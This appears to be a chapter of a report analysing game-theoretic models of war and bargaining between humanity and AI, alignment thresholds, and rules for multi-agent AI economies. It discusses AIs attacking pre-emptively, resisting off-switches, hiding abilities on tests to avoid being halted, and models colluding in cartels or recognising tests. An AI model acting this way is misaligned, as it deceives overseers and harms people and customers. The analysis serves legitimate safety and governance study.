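Peace and war are both Nash equilibria, because neither side gains by attacking if it expects peace, but a side that expects an attack gets 500 instead of nothing by attacking too. With these payoffs, peace could survive a good deal of mutual suspicion. Humanity does better by keeping the peace as long as it thinks the chance of an AI attack is below 80 per cent, and the AI does better by keeping it as long as it thinks the chance of a human attack is below about 67 per cent.

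A more moderate dependence may not be enough to keep the peace. Suppose peace is worth 3,500 to each side, but the AI could get 4,000 by attacking a peaceful humanity, while humanity could get 3,000 by attacking a peaceful AI. Humanity would prefer peace if it could count on the AI not to attack. But the AI does better by attacking whether or not humanity attacks, so humanity expects an attack and attacks too.

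An AI that learned to run its own power stations and factories could turn the first situation into the second. It would lose less by disabling its human partners, so it would gain more from a successful attack. Once that gain exceeded the value of peace, the peaceful equilibrium would disappear.

### What would a peaceful deal leave people with?

People can accept a peaceful deal and still be worse off than before AI. Mohseni shows this with a formal model in which humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point, which is what they would get if bargaining failed. That could be much worse than life before AI, the model's no-interaction baseline, because the AI might take land and energy that people once had to themselves.

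Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. People would then need a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, when they had all of them. An AI that gives no weight to human interests will leave people that fifth only if they have enough leverage, which can come from two sources.

One thing that could sustain the relationship is the AI's need for human help. Let *θ* be the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. As in the bidding for human help, the AI will give up at most what that help adds, which is 40 per cent of the resources when *θ* is 0.6. People gain from the relationship only if they get more than 20 per cent, so any human share between 20 and 40 per cent would leave both sides better off. When *θ* is 0.8, the AI would give up at most 20 per cent, and no share would benefit both. Exchange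 alone can therefore sustain the relationship only while *θ* is below 0.8.

This limit depends on the share of its output that the AI would lose without people, not on its total output. If the AI could produce a thousand times as much both with and without people, it would still give up at most the same share for their help.

People's other source of leverage is the damage they could do if bargaining failed. Let *D* be that damage as a fraction of the AI's full output. The two sources add up, so in this example people can stay above their baseline only if

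(1 − *θ*) + *D* > 0.2.

Suppose a fully independent AI produces 100 units and people could destroy 30 of them. It would rather leave people 20 per cent of the resources than lose those 30 units. If its output grows to 1,000 and people can still destroy only 30, the share they can destroy, *D*, falls to 0.03, and the AI will give up at most 3 per cent. Even while the threat works, the relationship is not mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

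#### Why a good deal may not happen

People have leverage while an AI needs their help, so they could get a good deal, but an AI that bargains hard may still get a much better share. Suppose a breakdown in bargaining would cut human wellbeing to half its level before AI. In Mohseni's formal model, people would then accept about 8 per cent of the resources, although they need 20 per cent to match their old lives. An AI with enough bargaining power could hold them close to 8 per cent.

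Mohseni also traces a path on which the AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining, and conflict becomes more costly for people. On this path, people need a third of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. A mutually beneficial deal remains possible until the AI can produce two thirds of its output alone. But the deal the two sides actually reach starts to leave people worse off than before AI much earlier, when the AI can produce about 34 per cent of its output alone.

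Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AIs will become more independent as they grow more capable. If AIs could do all human work and had robots that could build and maintain computers, they would no longer depend on people. But the economy might keep creating new tasks for humans, in which case AIs might continue to depend on them.

### How much would an independent AI have to care?

Once an AI neither needs nor fears people, it will leave them a fifth of the resources only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents alignment as a number *α* between 0 and 1. The AI's payoff is (1 − *α*) times its output towards its own goal, plus *α* times human wellbeing. Its capability is the output it could produce if it used all the resources.

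At a capability of 10, leaving people a share of 0.2 costs the AI 2 units of output. It raises human wellbeing from 0 to the baseline, which is about 0.63 in Mohseni's units. The AI gains overall only if

0.63*α* > 2(1 − *α*),

so *α* must be above about 0.76. At a capability of 100, the same share costs 20 units of output and the minimum rises to 0.97.

These minimums hold for any bargain that leaves both sides better off. If the AI has all the bargaining power, they rise to 0.84 and 0.98. In this formal model, the first resources people receive help them most, and such an AI stops giving when the next bit would help them too little to justify giving it up.

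The numbers depend on the units chosen for output and wellbeing. If the same human wellbeing were measured on a scale ten times as large, the baseline would be 6.3 instead of 0.63.

| AI's capability | Minimum alignment in Mohseni's units | Minimum with the larger wellbeing scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.97 |

An alignment of 0.76 therefore does not mean that an AI is "76 per cent aligned" in any everyday sense. But on either scale, the minimum approaches 1 as capability grows.

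That trend depends on the AI's appetite for resources continuing to grow relative to human need, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. An AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible can always use another computer, but one that wants to find the first million can finish. In Mohseni's simulated cases where the AI had high independence and bargaining power and people stood to lose a lot from conflict, the median alignment required was 0.984 when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability and 0.511 when it did not.

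The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has also argued that the outcome depends on whether AIs care about us. According to Mohseni, Hinton thinks an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. That care would also have to survive competition from AIs that keep more for themselves.

### Would people remain useful?

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that there may still be well-paid jobs for most people even if AI is better at every task. His reason is comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up the least by doing a job. Suppose an AI could repair a server, but could earn $500 by using the same computing time elsewhere. If a technician will do the repair for $50, the AI gains by hiring the technician, even if it would do the repair better.

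This works only if keeping the technician alive does not use up whatever the AI is short of. Smith acknowledges the exception: if energy can be turned into more computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable. Suppose the energy and land that support the technician could run $600 worth of computing. The AI saves less than $500 by hiring the technician, so it would rather have the energy and land.

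Salib and Goldstein accept this exception but think a very capable AI might remove the shortage, for example by helping to build fusion reactors. If it were then short of specialised chips, it could gain by hiring people, who don't need those chips to live. So the future of human work may depend more on which resource AIs run short of than on how clever they become.

Even useful people may not earn enough to stay above their baseline. Work that added only 5 per cent to an AI's output would earn them at most a quarter of what they need in the earlier example. Mohseni also cites economic research showing that once AI can do every job, wages fall to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. If the computing needed for a repair costs $1, the technician cannot charge more than $1, even if a working server is worth much more.

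#### Mitochondria, horses and cats

Very unequal partnerships have lasted in nature. Mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Our cells still need that energy, and most of the mitochondria's genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, which put the host cell in control.

Mohseni thinks mutually beneficial relationships between unequal partners last because the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Horses and mules also became less useful when tractors and motor vehicles arrived, and their US population fell by more than half.

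Domestication can be comfortable for the weaker partner. A well-fed house cat may live better than a wild one, and people in a similar position could be materially better off than before AI. Mohseni's main formal model would count this as mutualism, because it measures only what people get from their resources. Many people would object to losing control of their lives, even if they had everything they needed.

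An extension of the formal model includes control, meaning people's ability to correct the AI. Suppose control accounts for 30 per cent of what people value, no material gain can compensate for losing it entirely, and the AI can fully achieve its goal unless people correct it. If full control would let people correct the AI half the time, a hard-bargaining AI needs an alignment of at least 0.63 to accept it. If they could correct it 90 per cent of the time, the minimum rises to 0.75, because more effective oversight would more often keep the AI from fully achieving its goal.

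### Could people live on what they own?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that sharing values with future AIs matters less than sharing a law that all parties accept. Under such a law, people who could not earn enough might still retire and live on income from their property.

AIs might support this law out of self-interest. They would need secure property to trade with each other, and taking everything from people could make every owner nervous. Salib and Goldstein give an example from Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants whose families had converted from Judaism. Lenders could not recover their money from imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants in general.

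The same example shows the argument's weakness, because the Inquisition continued even though the seizures damaged Portugal's economy. AIs could also write a law that protected only AI property, and other AIs might find it as predictable as one that protected everyone's.

Mohseni replies that someone must enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces it, people depend on whether that AI cares about them. If each AI has an internal constraint that makes it obey the law, that constraint is itself a form of alignment. Good institutions could still help by making attackers lose something, but only while that loss remains large compared with what an AI can produce.

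If AIs remain obedient tools, people who don't control them still face this problem, because they depend on those who do. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the chips and other inputs that the AI needs. This group stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its baseline when independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because the example assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and loses more in a conflict. If the majority had the small group's bargaining power and losses from conflict, it would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

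### Would AIs leave people alone?

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people might also have no reason to harm them. Mohseni partly agrees. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails and keep the lives they had before AI. But the relationship is no longer mutualism, because neither side benefits from the other.

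However, even an AI without hostile intentions might not leave people alone. If people need electricity for heating and an AI will pay ten times as much to run its computers, it can leave them cold just by outbidding them. An AI with insatiable goals would eventually want resources that people use, even if it never thought about the people.

The AI might still be willing to leave people a small share of resources. If it made resources 50 times as productive in human hands, people would need only 2 per cent of them to be as well off as they were before AI. At a capability of 100, the AI would give up 2 units of output by leaving them that share, the same as by leaving them 20 per cent at a capability of 10. The minimum alignment would therefore stay at 0.76 instead of rising to 0.97.

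This is a serious objection to the claim that alignment must become nearly perfect. It does not show that alignment is unnecessary, because an AI with no concern for people and nothing to fear from them still gains by taking the last 2 per cent. There may also be a limit to how little people can live on, since better technology can reduce the land, food and energy they need, but not to zero.

### Why today's terms may not last

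Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose humanity and an AI each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war over 100 units of resources, and fighting would destroy 20 of them. Each can expect 40 units from war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40.

A deal is harder if one side is growing stronger. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of each year's resources and give the winner the rest. People would have an 80 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 10 per cent chance next year.

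| What happens | Humanity's expected total | AI's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 128 | 32 |
| The AI gives people 65 units in each year | 130 | 70 |
| The AI gives people everything this year, then the least they will accept | about 108 | about 92 |

Both people and the AI would prefer a deal that gives people 65 units a year to a war. But next year people could expect only 8 units from a war, so the AI would need to offer them little more than that, and they have no reason to believe its promise of 65. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, they would end up with about 108 units, less than the 128 they can expect from attacking now. The AI can also work out that people would gain more by attacking, so it may attack first.

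Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent this kind of shift in power. Sudden shifts are the most dangerous because they leave little time to compensate the side losing power. If people's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent by next year, they could still count on at least 40 units then. The AI could keep the peace by giving them 90 units this year, for a total of 130, and they would not have to trust any promise.

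Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this trap because it benefits both sides. In the example with the sudden shift, trade could keep the peace if it brought people more than 20 extra units this year. Gains next year are less reassuring, since the stronger AI could keep most of them.

Some compromises would shift power between people and AIs. An AI that agrees to an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, while one that people allow to improve itself a little would become slightly stronger. Goldstein therefore expects disputes over off-switches and self-improvement to be especially hard to settle.

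#### Halting development instead

Instead of going to war, people may be able to stop an AI from becoming more capable. In another of Mohseni's results, they do so whenever they expect the next agreement to be worse for them than the current one. This can waste gains that both sides could have shared. A binding promise from the AI would prevent that waste, but the AI might later become clever enough to escape it.

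Moderate alignment can make people more likely to halt AI development wastefully. Mohseni considered many combinations of later independence and bargaining power in one example. People halted development wastefully in 65 per cent of the combinations when the AI's alignment was zero, and in 86 per cent when it was 0.8. The better-aligned AI had given people a better first agreement, so they had more to lose by continuing. The figure fell to 43 per cent at an alignment of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

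People also need to know how capable an AI is before they can decide whether to halt it. If they halt every AI that looks highly capable, each capable AI has a reason to perform badly on tests. Suppose an AI values being allowed to continue at 100 points, and testers catch half of the AIs that hide their abilities. Hiding then gains the AI 50 points on average, so it is worthwhile if the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 50 points.

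Hidden abilities could also make war more likely by making people overconfident. If both sides thought they had a 70 per cent chance of winning the war over 100 units, each would expect 56 from fighting, and no peaceful split could satisfy both. Even an AI that cared about people might hide its abilities if it wanted to continue existing, so catching it doing this would not show that it was misaligned.

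## What rules would make dealings between AIs benefit people?

If Ben sells Ana a bicycle with a cracked frame, she can warn her friends about him and take him to court. Ben knows this, so he has a reason to be honest even if he never expects to deal with her again. Most AI agents have no such reason, because an agent may forget its last deal, return under another name, and own nothing that a court could seize.

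*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* is a 2026 memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It names five areas for action: identifying agents, testing how they interact, monitoring them, reporting incidents, and rewarding good behaviour through liability, insurance and purchasing standards. Some of these ideas have now been trialled, with very mixed results.

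### Lasting identities

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose giving each agent an identifier that works like a car's number plate. An agent registers with a third party, which records the person or company legally responsible for it. Others see only the identifier. Ben's agent could ignore the identifier in a small sale, but before a large one it could ask which model the other agent runs on and what its principal has authorised. If the other agent did harm, the legal process could reveal its principal.

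Unlike people, who have one body each, agents can split, merge and copy themselves. If someone runs 100 copies of an agent under separate identities and one cheats, the other 99 keep clean records. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want registries to track how agents descend from one another.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classic reputation systems do not deal with owners who replace an agent's code. Ben could earn trust for an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to join cartels, and then switch it to Opus 5, which joined them. A registry that listed the underlying model would expose the switch only if Ben updated the entry honestly or somebody checked it.

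Governments are at different stages of setting up ways to identify AI agents. China published a national standard in June 2026 that includes a unified identity system for agents, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). Estonia plans to tie agents' identities to their users, which *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes as an extension of the country's existing system and not a grant of legal personhood. The US government had no unified system across its agencies in August, according to *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026). Internet standards groups were still debating how to identify agents late in the year. A record of everything Ana's agent does would also reveal much of what Ana does, and *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) asks what identifying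 an agent means for the person behind it.

### Reputation records

Once agents have lasting names, strangers can punish them for cheating somebody else. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which no two agents meet twice. Agents alternate between giving and receiving. A giver can give up an amount *c* so that the receiver gains a larger amount *b*. The receiver then posts a public message about what the giver did.

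Suppose giving costs $5 and is worth $10 to the receiver. An agent that gives today pays $5 but keeps the good reputation it needs to receive $10 when its turn comes. Giving is worthwhile if 10*δ* is at least 5, so *δ*, the weight the agent puts on the next round, must be at least 0.5. In general, *δ* must be at least *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of giving and *b* is the benefit to the receiver. As in other repeated games, cooperation fails if everyone knows when the game will end, and everyone refusing to give is always an equilibrium too.

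In the experiments, gossip increased cooperation, and agents gradually shut out those that never gave. The agents also coped with some false messages by checking them against their own experience. Simple good-or-bad ratings could not fully replace written messages, which also conveyed what the community expected.

A broader comparison was less encouraging. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games that, like the bicycle exchange, reward cheating in a single encounter. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where zero means all players cheat.

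| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, with only the agent's own history | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator | 70% |
| A contract | 80% |

The models had their partners' records but used them badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Newer models may use records better, but a reputation system needs agents that reward good behaviour as well as a database that records it.

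The database can also be full of false or useless entries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, a set of public registries for AI agents. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. ERC-8004 had more than 170,000 registrations by May 2026, within four months of its launch. Across the three blockchains studied, only 3 to 15 per cent of registered agents had a valid file and a live service, and 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. Without those reviewers' feedback, 16 per cent of the rated agents on Ethereum had no valid reviews left, compared with 78 and 87 per cent on the other two blockchains.

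Forging or ruining a reputation typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent elsewhere. The registry forbids owners from rating their own agents, but Ben can do so from a second account. If the registry required proof of payment with each review, he could no longer invent customers for free, but he could still buy from himself and lose only the transaction fees.

Even if no one falsifies the records, it is hard to decide how long to penalize an agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether an agent that breaks one contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. Forgiving the agent gives it a reason to behave well again, but also reduces the penalty for cheating.

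### Making the principal pay

Liability gives Ana a reason to care how her agent treats Ben. If she has to pay enough for each lie that is discovered, an honest agent will leave her better off than a dishonest one.

Courts may hesitate to make Ana pay. Hadfield and Koh explain that few legal systems hold people responsible for acts they could not foresee or prevent, and that a principal usually answers only for what an agent had actual or apparent authority to do. An instruction like "go make $1 million" leaves that authority unclear. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* favoured assigning responsibility in advance. One way is strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm even if nobody proves it was at fault. The companies that configure the model, connect it to tools and deploy it would each be responsible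 for their own part. That makes sense because Ana can switch agents but cannot retrain the one she has.

Ben could escape liability by running his agent through a company with $100 in the bank. Making the agent a legal person could create the same loophole. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a form of legal personhood for companies run by agents, and Delaware has introduced a similar plan. Hadfield and colleagues warn that owners could use this status to shift liability onto their agents. A court can seize only what the agent owns, so liability would deter harm only if agents had to hold a deposit or insurance large enough to cover the harm they might do. The argument that AI property rights would help prevent war also depends on AIs having something to lose.

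Liability helps only victims who know that they have lost something, and Project Deal suggests that many would not.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator can make the one-off bicycle exchange safe without relying on reputation. Suppose it promises to honour the deal for both agents if both let it decide, and to cheat on an agent's behalf if only that agent does. When Ben's agent uses the mediator, Ana's gets 3 points by using it too, 1 by cheating and 0 by honouring the deal on its own. When Ben's agent cheats on its own, Ana's gets 1 point whether it cheats or uses the mediator. Using the mediator is therefore never worse than cheating, and sometimes better. The agents don't have to read each other's code, but they do have to trust the mediator.

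A contract changes the payoffs instead. If a player who cheats an honest partner must give that partner 2.5 points, the cheat's score falls from 5 points to 2.5, which is less than the 3 points for honesty.

In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the agents proposed mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Weak models benefited much less. With a mediator, GPT-4o achieved 24 per cent of the possible gain and Gemini 3 Flash about 86 per cent. The researchers then simulated users who kept switching to better-scoring models. Cooperation rose to almost 100 per cent under mediators, contracts and repeated play, but nearly vanished without these arrangements. Competition between AI models can therefore favour cooperative ones if the rules already reward cooperation.

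Mediators can harm people because they serve whoever uses them. If three shops let one mediator set their prices, it could hold the price of a lock at $20 more reliably than the shops' own agents could. A mediator that depends on fees may also favour a dealer who uses it a thousand times a year over Ana, who uses it once.

### Fines for collusion

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents run competing firms that each sold two products. The agents could collude by taking one product each. The study ran this game 90 times under each of three sets of rules.

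| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Published rules with warnings, fines and suspension | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Under the published rules, a simple program checked market data for signs of collusion. Fines began at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to 100 per cent for repeat offences, and firms could earn back their good standing.

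Purely selfish agents will stop colluding if the chance of a penalty times its size is at least the extra profit from collusion. If collusion earns a firm $200 more per round and the program catches it 40 per cent of the time, the penalty must be at least $500. Unlike most antitrust law, this rule does not require proof that the firms agreed on anything.

The agents often ignored the threat of a penalty until they received one. The program took some action against them in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in all. It also checked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, namely firms that specialised and products with one dominant seller. Agents that learned to avoid those patterns could therefore score well while keeping prices high in some other way. The firms' total profits fell by 16 per cent, but fines may account for part of that, so it is unclear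 how much customers gained. Suspending one of only two firms would also temporarily leave customers with a monopoly.

### Testing agents in groups

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends that pre-release tests cover interacting agents as well as single agents. Opus 5, for example, joined cartels with other companies' models despite doing well in Anthropic's own audit.

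But an agent's behaviour depends on which other agents it deals with. Ten models can form 120 groups of three, and each new version adds more. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test, as Fable 5 may have done in the vending-machine arena.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest that companies also publish regular "model deployment cards" on what their models did after release, including attempts at collusion. The cards would cover how models behaved with real customers and in unplanned combinations of agents. Because the companies would be reporting their own failures, outside auditors would need access to the underlying data.

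### Could agents settle disputes that people leave alone?

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, hopes that agents will help people as well as avoid harming them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that neighbours could settle problems such as pollution by private agreement if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, so people rely on blunt rules or put up with the problem. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that personal agents could make bargaining cheap enough for people to reach more of these agreements.

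Suppose a loud party is worth $60 to Ana and would cost Ben $40 in lost sleep. The result depends on who starts with the right to decide.

| Starting rule | What happens | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben can insist on quiet | Ana pays Ben $50 and holds the party | +$10 | +$10 |
| Ana can make noise | Ana holds the party without paying | +$60 | −$40 |

Under the first rule, a deal creates $20 of value, but if negotiating costs each side $15 in time and embarrassment, neither will bother and there will be no party. AI agents that can negotiate for a few cents make the deal worthwhile. If Ben has an exam the next morning and quiet is worth $90 to him, the agents will find no price that suits both sides, and he will get his sleep. A fixed ban or a fixed permission would give the wrong result on one of those two nights.

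The party goes ahead on the ordinary night under either rule, but Ben is $50 better off under the first. Krier accepts that agents cannot decide who should start with which right and leaves that to existing law and democratic politics. Krier also wants the state to enforce the deals and to ban some things outright, such as making biological weapons.

#### Why cheap bargaining may not be enough

Even with faster negotiation, people can lie about what something is worth to them. Ben's agent can claim that the lost sleep would cost him $58, and Ana's can claim that the party is worth only $45. Both may then hold out and lose a good deal, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's result on private information predicts. Krier suggests an occasional charge based on the price a person claims, so that exaggeration costs money. But a sick person who really needs quiet and has little money would also have to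 pay it.

If Ana has the right to make noise, she could also threaten to hold a party she doesn't want unless Ben pays her $30. Awkwardness stops most neighbours from doing this, but it might not stop their agents.

A stronger agent can get its user a better price. Any payment between $40 and $60 benefits both neighbours, but a strong agent could get Ana the party for $41. One reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's site objected that contracts for everything would favour the rich, who would have better agents. Krier expects good agents to become cheap, and notes that a billionaire's phone works no better than anyone else's. But stronger agents got better prices in Project Deal, which is a reason for doubt.

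Even if everyone had an equally capable agent, some people would still be richer than others. If Ben is behind on his rent, he may give up a night's sleep for $15 when a richer neighbour would refuse $200. The price then reflects how badly he needs money as well as how badly he needs sleep. Krier acknowledges the problem and proposes equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions.

People without an agent can lose the most. Suppose Cara lives on the other side of Ana, and the party costs her $30 in lost sleep. Ana and Ben gain $20 from their deal, but Cara's loss leaves the three neighbours $10 worse off in total. Krier proposes publicly funded agents or vouchers, much like public defenders. These would help Cara only if the rules also required the others to negotiate with her.

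The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a live trial of personal agents planned for June 2026 at a temporary village in California. Everyone who stayed more than a day would get an agent to arrange meetings and negotiate community decisions. The village is a favourable place to start, because people who choose to spend weeks together probably have more goodwill than neighbours in a noise dispute.

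### Conditional mutualism

People need more than a fair price from a lasting relationship with AIs. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes replacing the older ideal of a machine that simply obeys with "conditional mutualism under governance". Humans and AIs would develop together under institutions that keep the relationship reciprocal, reversible, psychologically safe and socially legitimate.

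The proposal adds conditions to catch problems that a count of gains and losses can miss. Suppose an AI manages all of Ana's money and makes her richer, but she can no longer understand her accounts or move to another service. She may be better off than if the AI had never existed, but the relationship would still fail the reversibility condition. That condition also protects her bargaining position, because the AI's provider has more reason to treat her well if she can leave.

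Chakraborty models the human-AI relationship with equations that have physical, psychological and social layers. In simulations, well-governed mutualism reached a high level of coexistence with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance could produce domination, relationships that lock people into small benefits, or AIs with little freedom to develop.

These results come from equations, not from observations of people or AIs. The equations include governance as a stabilising force, but they don't specify who would keep applying it to an AI that no longer needed people. Mohseni raises the same objection to relying on a shared law.

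### Do people treat cooperative AIs fairly?

Reciprocity also depends on people. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played games such as the prisoner's dilemma with a human or an AI. The players expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, so distrust cannot explain why they were less willing to cooperate with it. They took advantage of the cooperation they expected.

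This tendency varies by country. In a 2025 comparison by Karpus and colleagues, people in the United States exploited artificial agents more than they exploited humans, while people in Japan treated the two much alike. Conversation may help, as it did in *Playing Against the Machine*.

AI can also change how people treat each other. In a 2023 experiment, Hirokazu Shirado, Shunichi Kasahara and Nicholas Christakis had 300 people, in pairs, remotely drive small robotic vehicles in a game that rewarded taking turns to give way. Automatic braking made people more considerate. With automatic steering, they stopped returning each other's favours, and this continued after the researchers switched it off.

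If people exploit polite agents, users will have a reason to replace them with tougher ones. Suppose Ana's agent honours every deal and human sellers regularly cheat it. She could switch to an agent that cheats first, or the registries could record how human sellers behave, as well as agents. Recording sellers' behaviour would protect honest agents, but it would also give AI systems a shared file on the conduct of millions of people.
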